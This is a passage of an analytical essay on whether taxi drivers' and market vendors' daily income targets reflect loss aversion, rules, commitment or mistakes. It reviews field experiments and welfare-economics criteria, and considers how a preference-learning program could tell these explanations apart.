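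Andersen and colleagues suggest that reference dependence held the vendors back on the first day and weakened once they had experienced the new pay. If so, announcing new pay isn't enough to move a target, though it should be if the target is simply what a vendor expects to earn. But the vendors may just have needed a day to find out how easy the tally was.

Even the first day's results are hard to reconcile with a rigid income target. If a vendor always stopped at a fixed sum and counted the survey money toward it, he would have gone home after half a day when his pay doubled. The estimates rule out a fall in hours of more than about 1 percent.

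A raise this large is a poor test of loss aversion, though, because it takes people's earnings far past their targets. If pay rose from $30 to $60 an hour, both drivers would work longer than usual. The loss-averse driver with the $240 target would want to work 12.8 hours, and the neoclassical driver would want to work 16. An unexpected raise from $30 to $32 would distinguish them better, because the loss-averse driver would work less and the neoclassical driver would work more.

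The second-day response amounts to an elasticity of less than 0.02. An IRL program that attributed this response to the vendors' tastes, using the formula 1/ν for the elasticity, would estimate ν at about 60, which implies that vendors find work easy for eight hours and then suddenly unbearable. The market's opening hours explain part of the low elasticity, because vendors already stayed until after 6 p.m. and the market closed at 7. They could, however, have arrived earlier than their usual time of about 9:40 a.m.

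### A very expensive pack of betel nuts

A researcher can test whether income alone makes people stop working by giving them money without changing what the next hour pays. At about 10 one morning, a Westerner on the research team went to 20 vendors in the Shillong market and paid each of them 500 rupees, more than five days' earnings, for a pack of betel nuts that usually sold for 17. Another 59 vendors received nothing extra.

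The overpaid vendors went home at the same time as the others. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a working day shortened by 27 minutes. Overpaid vendors might have stayed hoping another Westerner would come, so the researchers also sent six local people to haggle over betel nuts and let these buyers keep whatever they saved. The overpaid vendors bargained as hard as the rest, which suggests that they hadn't lost interest in money.

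This rules out a vendor who counts the 500 rupees toward a fixed daily sum, because he would have packed up at once. It doesn't rule out a target that moves during the day. Suppose a vendor normally earns 90 rupees in nine hours, and his target absorbs 40 percent of a surprise every hour, as in the earlier example of a $50 surprise. At noon his target still hasn't absorbed 174 of the 500 rupees. But he isn't tired yet, and even a vendor who has passed his target will work for a while if the work is easy. If he is as loss-averse as the driver in the earlier examples, he will first want to leave after about 7.2 hours, at around 4:15 p.m. By then he has taken in 555 rupees and his target has risen to about 553, so he has almost no reason to leave early. Thakral and Tô similarly found that early earnings hardly affected when New York drivers stopped.

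One or two of the overpaid vendors left the market soon after 10 a.m. and came back around 4 p.m. A strongly loss-averse person with a moving target might do this, but so might someone with a week's earnings in his pocket and some shopping to do.

The vendors may also have kept the windfall separate from their ordinary takings, as the bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya seem to have done with their lottery prizes. Andersen and colleagues tried to make this less likely by delivering the windfall through a sale rather than a prize. A better experiment would make half of the overpayments at 10 a.m. and half at 4 p.m. Vendors with a fixed target would leave early after either one, but vendors with a slowly moving target would leave early only after the later one. If neither had an effect, the experiment couldn't show whether the vendors had no targets or didn't count this kind of money toward them.

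### Fares that disappear

Taxi drivers sometimes unexpectedly lose a fare when a passenger cancels a booking or doesn't turn up. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* uses these events in Singapore as a natural experiment, on the grounds that luck largely determines which driver loses which fare. After losing a fare, drivers worked longer and earned more per hour. They took fewer breaks, accepted more jobs, drove faster and went to places with more passengers. These results held after controls for market conditions and the time the driver had wasted.

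The effect on ending the shift was strongest when a driver's income was close to his average for a shift, and insignificant when his income was much lower or higher. An income target explains this well. Suppose a driver with a $240 target loses a $15 fare. If he has made $100, he would keep driving anyway, and if he has made $300, he has passed his target with or without the fare. But if the fare would have taken him from $225 to $240, he now has a reason to drive for another half hour. A neoclassical driver would ignore the $15 in all three cases.

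Drivers' response to a lost booking is better evidence for income targets than a correlation between income and stopping, because being tired or ending up in Queens doesn't cause a driver to lose a booking. But the loss-averse driver, the rule-follower and the committed driver would all try to make up the $15, so this response alone doesn't distinguish them. The timing helps a little. The effect was concentrated in the first hour and then faded quickly, which suggests a target that moves, since a driver with a fixed daily target would stay $15 behind until he had earned the money back. However, the drivers also earned more in that hour, and some of them may have stopped reacting because they had caught up.

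### Asking people about their targets

A researcher could ask workers whether they have a target. Ekman and colleagues did this in a survey after their experiment. Of the 63 sellers who answered, 32 said they had an earnings target, but only 7 of those said they would stop working if they reached it early. The other 25 said they would carry on. For most of these sellers, then, a target seems to be a hope or a way of measuring progress rather than a reason to stop working. The bonus also raised sales more among sellers who said they had a target than among those who said they didn't, but each group had only about 30 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

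The answers may not mean much. Because of an oversight in the questionnaire, the 30 sellers without a target also had to say what they would do on reaching it. Six of them (20 percent) said they would stop, compared with 22 percent of the sellers who had a target. People also reported their own behavior inaccurately. Only 5 of 31 sellers in the October group said they had worked more during their bonus period.

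The timing of the question also matters. If a driver who made $200 is asked in the evening what he had expected to make, he may say $200 because that figure is in his head, and he will seem to have stopped exactly at his target. A figure he gives in the morning can't depend on how the day went. If he names $240 before he starts, a researcher also can't change the target to $200 afterward to explain why he went home. Crawford, Jin, Meng and Yao (2025) elicited expectations from cabdrivers in the field, in *Expectations-based reference-dependence and labor supply*, and Blow and Crawford list this among the ways to make reference points predictable enough for a test.

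But a stated target, like a measured one, does not distinguish between the loss-averse driver, the rule-follower and the committed driver, because all three could truthfully say "$240" in the morning.

Researchers can also ask drivers what they believe and then correct their mistakes. In many cities, taxi drivers wait in long lines at airports although they would earn more per hour by driving around. They may like the rest and the certainty of a fare, or they may overestimate what the airport pays. J-PAL's *Errors, Efforts, and Earnings* describes a trial with 9,000 drivers in China that is meant to separate these explanations. Drivers receive personal feedback about earnings, demand forecasts and help with routes, both, or neither. In *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making*, an earlier design for 8,000 drivers, He and Xiahou (2025) planned to compare drivers' stated beliefs with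 their actual earnings and send some drivers a weekly report on their own fares.

If a driver leaves the airport line once he knows the figures, he was probably there because of a false belief. If he stays, he may like waiting, or he may be following a habit that no report will change. Drivers who stop at $240 could get a similar report showing how much more they would have made by working another hour on busy evenings. A rule-follower might give up his rule when he saw how much money it cost him, while a loss-averse driver who already knew what the hour would pay would have no reason to change.

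### Pay changes that workers do not notice

A worker who doesn't respond to a change in pay may not care about it or may not have noticed it. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* separates these explanations by observing the same people in an experiment and in their ordinary work. The main comparison includes about 1,100 workers in Great Britain who earn money on Prolific, an online platform where researchers post paid studies.

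For the ordinary week, the workers reported what they had expected to earn and how long they had worked, and the platform's records showed what they had actually earned. In the experiment, they searched for particular emojis in a grid. Every finished grid paid the same, but each one was larger and took longer than the last, so the pay per minute kept falling. Workers could quit whenever they liked. Each worker did three rounds. One paid the rate the worker had earlier said he wanted for five minutes' work, and the other two paid between 5 and 20 percent more or less, at random. The screen always showed the rate.

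The table gives the percentage change in working time associated with a 1 percent difference between actual and expected pay. Each cell has two figures because the researchers measured weekly pay both per task and per hour.

| | Ordinary week | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All differences from expected pay | 0.36 / 0.25 | 1.07 / 1.08 |
| Pay lower than expected | 0.18 / 0.03 | 1.42 / 1.40 |
| Pay higher than expected | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
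| Workers who remember their earnings exactly | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.13 / 1.14 |

In their ordinary work, people hardly reacted to unexpected pay, and the loss aversion they showed in the experiment disappeared. The last row suggests that this was because some workers did not keep close track of their earnings. The researchers judged how closely each worker had kept track by the error in what the worker remembered earning, compared with the platform's record. For someone with no error, the two settings gave similar elasticities. The larger the error, the weaker the response in the ordinary week, while the response in the experiment stayed the same. Workers responded to the pay they expected whether or not their memories were accurate.

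An observer with only the weekly figures would badly misjudge these workers' tastes. Elasticity equals 1/ν, so an elasticity of 0.25 makes ν equal to 4, which means work is 16 times as unpleasant after eight hours as after four. The experimental figure of 1.08 makes it only about twice as unpleasant for the same workers. The observer couldn't tell from the weekly record that the workers hadn't noticed the change.

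The last row is partly an extrapolation. For the per-task measure, the elasticity falls by 0.39 for each unit of recall error on a logarithmic scale. For it to fall from 1.00 to the average of 0.36, the typical error would have to be about 1.6 units, like remembering £100 after earning £20. Workers with very poor memories must therefore strongly influence the average. Recall accuracy was also not randomly assigned. People who keep track of their earnings may need the money more, and may respond more strongly for that reason.

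Even so, a weak response isn't good evidence of a preference unless we know the person noticed the change. Suppose a neoclassical driver assumes every evening pays $30 an hour and never checks. He works eight hours even on a $36 day, which leaves him about $5 worse off than if he had worked the 9.6 hours he would have chosen. He appears strongly attached to an eight-hour day. If his phone showed him his hourly earnings as he drove, he would stay longer on the $36 day, whereas a driver who really wanted to be home after eight hours would leave as usual.

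### Choosing the test that separates the explanations

The IRL counterpart to these experiments is active learning, in which the program chooses what to observe next. It computes what each candidate reward function, combined with a planner, predicts in each possible situation, and picks the situation where the predictions differ most. It can also ask the person to choose between options that the candidates rank differently.

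For example, suppose a program is used to infer whether a driver is loss-averse or follows a rule with a fixed target of $240, and his hours vary at random by about half an hour. On a day that pays $28 an hour, either kind of driver would work about 8.57 hours, so even a thousand such days would not distinguish the two explanations. At $36 an hour, a loss-averse driver would work about 7.68 hours and a rule-follower 6.67, and one day's record typically multiplies the odds in favor of the true explanation by about 8. At $25, they would work about 8 and 9.6 hours, and one day typically multiplies the odds by about 170. If the program can select which day to observe, it should therefore select a badly paid one.

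The best test depends on which explanations have not been ruled out. The table shows what we can learn from each kind of evidence about the four drivers in the earlier examples.

| Evidence | Can tell apart | Cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| A raise announced in advance | A rule-follower with a fixed sum from the other three | The other three, if targets rise with expected pay |
| A surprise gain or loss of fare money late in the shift | The neoclassical driver from the three with targets | The three with targets |
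| A target stated before the shift | A driver who stops near his target from the neoclassical driver | The three with targets |
| Choices between lotteries | The rule-follower from the loss-averse and committed drivers, if people treat lotteries and work alike | The loss-averse driver from the committed one |
| A report or display of earnings | A driver who didn't know what he was giving up from one who did | The loss-averse driver from the committed one |

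None of these separates the loss-averse driver from the committed one, who uses his target to stop himself from quitting early. At any given wage, both drivers work the same hours, so a program has to change something other than the wage to tell them apart.

Suppose the driver's app stops showing the day's total, he loses track of it, and on a $30 day he goes home after 6.4 hours instead of eight. The committed driver would do this without his target, but so would the loss-averse driver if he finds work as tiring as the second description of him implies, with θ at about 4.69. To tell them apart, before the driver sets out that morning, the program lets him pay a deposit that he will lose if he works less than eight hours. The committed driver knows he will want to quit in the afternoon, and in the morning he values being held to eight hours at $4.80, so he accepts. The loss-averse driver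 has no such conflict, and being held to eight hours would leave him worse off by the equivalent of $6, so he refuses.

Accepting the deposit is evidence of temptation only if the program assumes that the driver's choice in the morning expresses what he wants better than his choice after driving all day. But he might accept because he overestimates how energetic he will feel at four o'clock, and then regret it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to answers and deposits as much as to hours, since for any reward function, some planner will produce the same behavior.

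## Deciding whether an income target is a mistake or a value

Suppose we are sure that a driver aims to make $240 a day, because he names the figure every morning and goes home when he reaches it. Someone acting for him, such as a friend or a program that plans his shifts, still has to decide whether to respect the target or try to help him overcome it.

### What the target costs

Suppose first that the driver cares only about money and effort, and that ν is 1, so his best hours rise in proportion to the wage. He earns $25 an hour on one day and $35 on another. With a target of $240 a day, he works 9.6 hours on the first day and 6.86 on the second, a total of 16.46 hours for $480. If his hours were proportional to the wage, he could earn the same $480 in 15.57 hours, by working 6.49 hours on the first day and 9.08 on the second. The target makes him work 53 minutes more in total, and work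 longer on the day with the lower wage. With θ at 3.75, as in the earlier examples, this leaves him worse off by the equivalent of about $27.

He could avoid most of this loss by working eight hours on both days. He would again make $480, but in 16 hours, and would be $21 better off than with the target.

The loss shrinks quickly when pay varies less. If he earns $28 an hour one day and $32 the next, letting his hours follow the wage would save him only 0.14 hours, or about eight and a half minutes, and the target costs him about $4 over the two days. New York wages are usually close to what the calendar predicts, so a driver who adjusts his target to the calendar would lose little on most days, while one who keeps a $240 target all year would lose more.

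Now suppose he also feels 50 cents' worth of disappointment for each dollar he falls short of $240, while money above $240 keeps its full value. The last two columns of the table show his income minus his effort, added up over the $25 and $35 days, first without the disappointment and then with it.

| Plan | Hours at $25 | Hours at $35 | Income | Disappointment ignored | Disappointment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
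| Stop at $240 | 9.6 | 6.9 | $480 | $219 | $219 |
| Follow the wage | 6.5 | 9.1 | $480 | $246 | $208 |
| Treat $240 as a minimum | 9.6 | 9.3 | $567 | $231 | $231 |

If he follows the wage, he takes home only $162 on the bad day, and his disappointment is equivalent to losing $39. A helper who moved him to this plan would leave him $27 better off if the disappointment doesn't count, or $11 worse off if it does. In either case, treating $240 as a minimum is better for him than stopping at $240, provided that a dollar beyond $240 is worth at least 87 cents to him.

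Reck and Seibold (2026) analyze this problem in general in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*. They separate the direct effects on people of changing a reference point or a price from the effects that come through changes in behavior, and show that which of these matter for welfare depends on whether reference dependence is a bias. Applying this to German workers' retirement decisions, they found that small increases in the normal retirement age improve welfare, but that the welfare effect of paying people to retire later is ambiguous.

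In a simple model of loss aversion, the 2022 version of *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* found that lowering reference points robustly improves welfare. For example, on the day the driver earns $25 an hour, a target of $200 instead of $240 sends him home after 8 hours instead of 9.6. He is about $13 better off, whether or not disappointment at missing a target counts toward his welfare. But the result may not hold for someone who needs the target to keep himself working.

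### Four views of the target

Farber considers an income target an inefficient way to earn money, for the reason that the two-day example shows. In a 2008 passage that Blow and Crawford quote, he called it "clearly nonoptimal from a neoclassical perspective". That perspective assumes that the driver wants only money and rest, but we are trying to find out whether he also wants something else.

Blow and Crawford reply that reference dependence is "not inherently irrational", since a person can rank gains and losses as completely and consistently as levels of income. By "rational" they mean only that someone's choices are consistent with each other. A driver who went home after earning $240 every day out of superstition would also be consistent, so their defense shows only that the target could be a value.

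They are less forgiving of narrow bracketing, which they call irrational from a lifetime point of view. Loss aversion could therefore be part of what the driver values, while his habit of judging each day's income separately is a mistake. If he judged both days together against a target of $480, he could work more when the wage is higher, reach the target exactly and feel no disappointment. He would gain the full $27 without changing his attitude to losses.

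A daily target may be a sensible commitment for a driver who is tempted to quit early, because he can't trust himself to make up a bad day later. Judged by what he wants in the morning, a $240 target leaves the committed driver from the earlier examples about $5 better off than no target over two days that pay $28 and $32 an hour. If the days pay $25 and $35 an hour, it doesn't help at all. On the bad day he would have planned to work 6.7 hours. He works 5.3 without a target and 8 with one, which is just as far from his plan, and he still goes home $40 short and disappointed. On the good day he passes $240 and stops when he would have stopped anyway. As a commitment, the target is useful only if he adjusts it to the day.

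A committed driver who often misses his target may still be right to set one. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe someone who bets money that she will exercise and then watches television three times out of four. She loses money, but the bet may be worth making because it gives her a reason to exercise.

### Three ways to change the price of chocolate

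In the essay *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three experiments on what people will pay for chocolates. In the first, the digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay. In the second, the seller is either polite or very rude. In the third, the chocolates are either delicious or disgusting. Armstrong expects people to pay less if the seller is rude or the chocolates are disgusting. Almost everyone regards the effect of the digits as a bias and the effect of taste as a preference, but people would probably disagree about the effect of rudeness.

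In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price, so an observer can't tell from the prices alone which detail people care about. Similarly, a driver might go home an hour early because he saw a low number on an advertisement, because he had expected to make less that day, or because his daughter is home for dinner. Hardly anyone would call the advertisement's influence a preference, or his wish to be home for dinner a bias. The expectation, which sets many drivers' targets according to the theory, is a disputed case, like the rude seller.

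Armstrong hopes that programs can learn to make these distinctions from the mental models people have of themselves and each other, since people mostly agree about who is being irrational. This would work well for the advertisement and the dinner, but less well for the income target, which even specialists disagree about.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing more choices would not remove the need for such judgments. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices alone can't reveal what makes people better off, even if those people are perfectly rational. Economists have therefore proposed further criteria for deciding when a choice is a mistake.

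### Does experience remove it?

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) suggests giving more weight to the choices of experienced people. It cites a study of credit cards where new customers paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones. Each time customers paid a fee, such as a late fee, they became about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. If the new customers had been happy to pay $30 for the convenience of paying late, they would presumably have kept doing so.

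Farber looked for similar learning among 17,076 drivers who appear in the New York records from 2010 on but not in 2009. Their wage elasticity was about 0.3 in their second week, 0.6 after six months and 0.7 from the third year. Night drivers changed most, from about 0.15 in the first week to 0.8. Drivers who quit within 12 shifts had an elasticity of 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for longer-lasting drivers over their first 12 shifts. Their departure doesn't explain the increase, because elasticity also rose among drivers who stayed for more than 28 shifts. Farber concluded that drivers learn to optimize, and that those who respond least to pay are more likely to leave.

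This is good evidence that drivers learn to work longer when pay is high. It is weaker evidence that they abandon income targets, because even the newest drivers and those who soon quit had positive elasticities. A new driver without a target would also respond little to pay if he couldn't yet tell which evenings paid well. Farber's elasticities suggest that experience corrects a mistake, but Thakral and Tô found a larger income effect among experienced drivers, which is evidence against this.

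Neither conclusion is safe, because a driver who goes home too early isn't alerted to his mistake the way a customer who pays late is when the bill includes a fee. Beshears and colleagues list limited personal experience as a reason to distrust choices, and give the example of saving for retirement, which people do only once. Experience can also strengthen a habit, or lead a driver to come to value reaching his target.

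### Does the driver disown it?

We could instead show the driver what his target costs him and ask whether he wants to keep it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did something like this in a laboratory. They asked people which general rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and pointed out where their choices broke the rules they had chosen. Many people changed their choices to fit the rules. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, use a similar procedure to measure attitudes to risk, because people's first answers may contain mistakes.

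*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that some people who break a rule may consider this rational and keep doing it on purpose. It also notes that the experiments on this question involve some "education" or "preaching", so a person who changes his mind may have seen his error or may just have given in to the experimenter.

The driver's answer could depend on how we describe the alternative. If we tell him he could make $480 in 15.6 hours instead of 16.5, he will probably want to change. If we tell him he would come home with $162 on Monday and $318 on Thursday, he may think of Monday evening and refuse. Both descriptions are accurate, but the daily figures encourage him to dwell on disappointments that the two-day total encourages him to ignore. We would have to decide which description is fair before treating his answer as decisive.

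People also give different answers at different times. Beshears and colleagues note that a researcher can ask a diner how many courses she wants while she is trying on a wedding dress or while she is looking at the dessert tray. They see this variety as an advantage of asking people instead of only watching them, but the researcher still has to decide which answer to follow.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, show why we can't settle whether an income target is a mistake or a value by asking drivers which of their own choices should count. Suppose a driver wants in the morning to work eight hours but wants in the afternoon to stop early. If we ask him in the morning which choice should count, he answers while he still holds one of the two conflicting preferences. We could let him choose when to be asked, but he would make that choice at a particular time too, and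 we could question it in the same way without end.

Even so, it would be odd to ignore what people say about their own lives. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey from around 2000 in which 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 percent had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to quit. The attempts make the statements more credible. Likewise, a driver who calls his income target foolish and has tried several times to keep working after reaching it gives us better evidence that the target is a mistake than one who merely agrees when a researcher suggests it is.

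### Does an irrelevant detail change it?

The influence of the social security digits looks like a bias because the digits have nothing to do with chocolate. Bernheim and Rangel call such details ancillary conditions, features of a choice that may affect what someone does but that a person deciding on their behalf would ignore. Other examples are the order in which options appear and which one is labeled "status quo".

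Suppose the driver earns $30 an hour in fares and his app starts including his $20 in tips in the total on the screen. He got the tips before too, but the total now reaches $240 after seven hours and twenty minutes, and he goes home 40 minutes earlier than before. His stopping time depends on what the app counts, so he can't be aiming for a particular standard of living.

This shows that his choices conflict but not which is right. Bernheim and Rangel say that someone unambiguously chooses one option over another if he never picks the other when both are available. The driver picks eight hours with one display and a shorter shift with the other, so by this criterion neither is better for him. They recommend following people's choices where the choices agree and accepting the ambiguity where they don't. A program planning his shift therefore couldn't use the criterion to decide whether he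 should work those 40 minutes.

Deciding which details are irrelevant is also hard. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a detail would mean the same thing if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red when another person picks it for you, so its color is part of what you get. Suppose a dispatcher decides when the driver goes home and sends him off with $200. If the driver is disappointed, falling short of $240 is part of his experience, like the color of the car, and the dispatcher should consider it. If he doesn't mind, the target mattered only when he made the decision himself. A committed driver might even be relieved, since he no longer has to keep himself at work.

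This test depends on how the driver feels after someone else has chosen for him, which his own choices don't reveal. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may disagree about which choices count as mistakes.

### Does it rest on a false belief?

Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake only if the person misperceives the options and chooses differently when perceiving them correctly. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We don't infer from this that the visitors care little about their safety. By the same standard, a driver makes a mistake if he quits on a $35 evening because he thinks it is an ordinary one, but would keep driving if he knew it wasn't.

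We could test what the driver believes by offering him bets on whether the next hour will be a good one and comparing the odds he accepts with the records. Kőszegi and Rabin use bets this way in their example of the gambler's fallacy, but they warn in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that bets are misleading when a person already has something at stake. Suppose the driver correctly thinks that good and bad hours are equally likely, and a good hour would take him past his target. If a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to him below the target as above it, he would rather win the bet after a bad hour. He will therefore bet as if the chance of a bad hour were 60 percent, and we will mistake his loss aversion for pessimism.

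False beliefs are the least controversial kind of mistake, but many drivers who stop at an income target may not be acting on one. A driver can know that he would earn $35 in the next hour and still go home once he has made $240.

Even when we know that someone predicted their own choice wrongly, we may not know how to help them. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who expects to give birth without anesthetics and would commit herself to doing so, but asks for them during labor. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may have wanted a natural birth all along but been unable to go through with it, in which case it would have been better to hold her to her plan. A driver who plans to work eight hours and quits after 6.4 may likewise have misjudged how tired he would be, or have given in to temptation.

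Another of their examples suggests a way to distinguish the two. Someone bets on what she will order tomorrow. She bets on a full meal if she is hungry when she bets and an appetizer if she isn't, although her order will depend only on tomorrow's hunger. We could ask the driver to predict tomorrow's hours both when fresh and when exhausted. If he predicts longer hours when fresh, but his tiredness when predicting doesn't affect how long he works the next day, he is misjudging how tired he will be. Kőszegi and Rabin know of no self-control problem that would produce this pattern.

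### The smoker and the planner

A choice can pass most of these tests without expressing a value. Neither years of experience nor an effective treatment would stop Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, from smoking. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may know them and believe that he would relapse whatever he did. Steinhardt and Evans argue that an assistant that stopped offering him cigarettes would not be imposing its own values on him. People can tell that Bob doesn't value smoking because they have seen addiction and know something about what people want, but this knowledge is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

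We know much less about income targets than about smoking. Many people have watched a relative try to quit smoking, but few know whether the satisfaction of reaching $240 is worth an extra hour's driving. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to rely on the choices people make after reflection, which can include consulting experts or trying out the options. The driver could work for a month with his target and a month without it, then decide. He would learn what the later hours pay and how it feels to go home with $162. This seems better than asking him any single question, though he may still prefer whatever he is used to.

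Beshears and colleagues would probably leave the driver alone until he has tried both. They think governments should offer advice only when several measures of people's interests agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. But a program that plans shifts always has to suggest some number of hours, and suggesting his usual hours favors treating his target as a value rather than a mistake.

The program can still choose sensibly without knowing whether the target is a mistake. In the two-day example, following the wage is worth $246 to the driver if his disappointment doesn't count and $208 if it does, while treating $240 as a minimum is worth $231 in both cases. Following the wage is better only if the program estimates the chance that the disappointment counts at less than about 41 percent. If it treats both possibilities as equally likely, it should plan for him to reach $240 on the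 bad day and keep driving on the good one, and let him go home earlier if he wants to.
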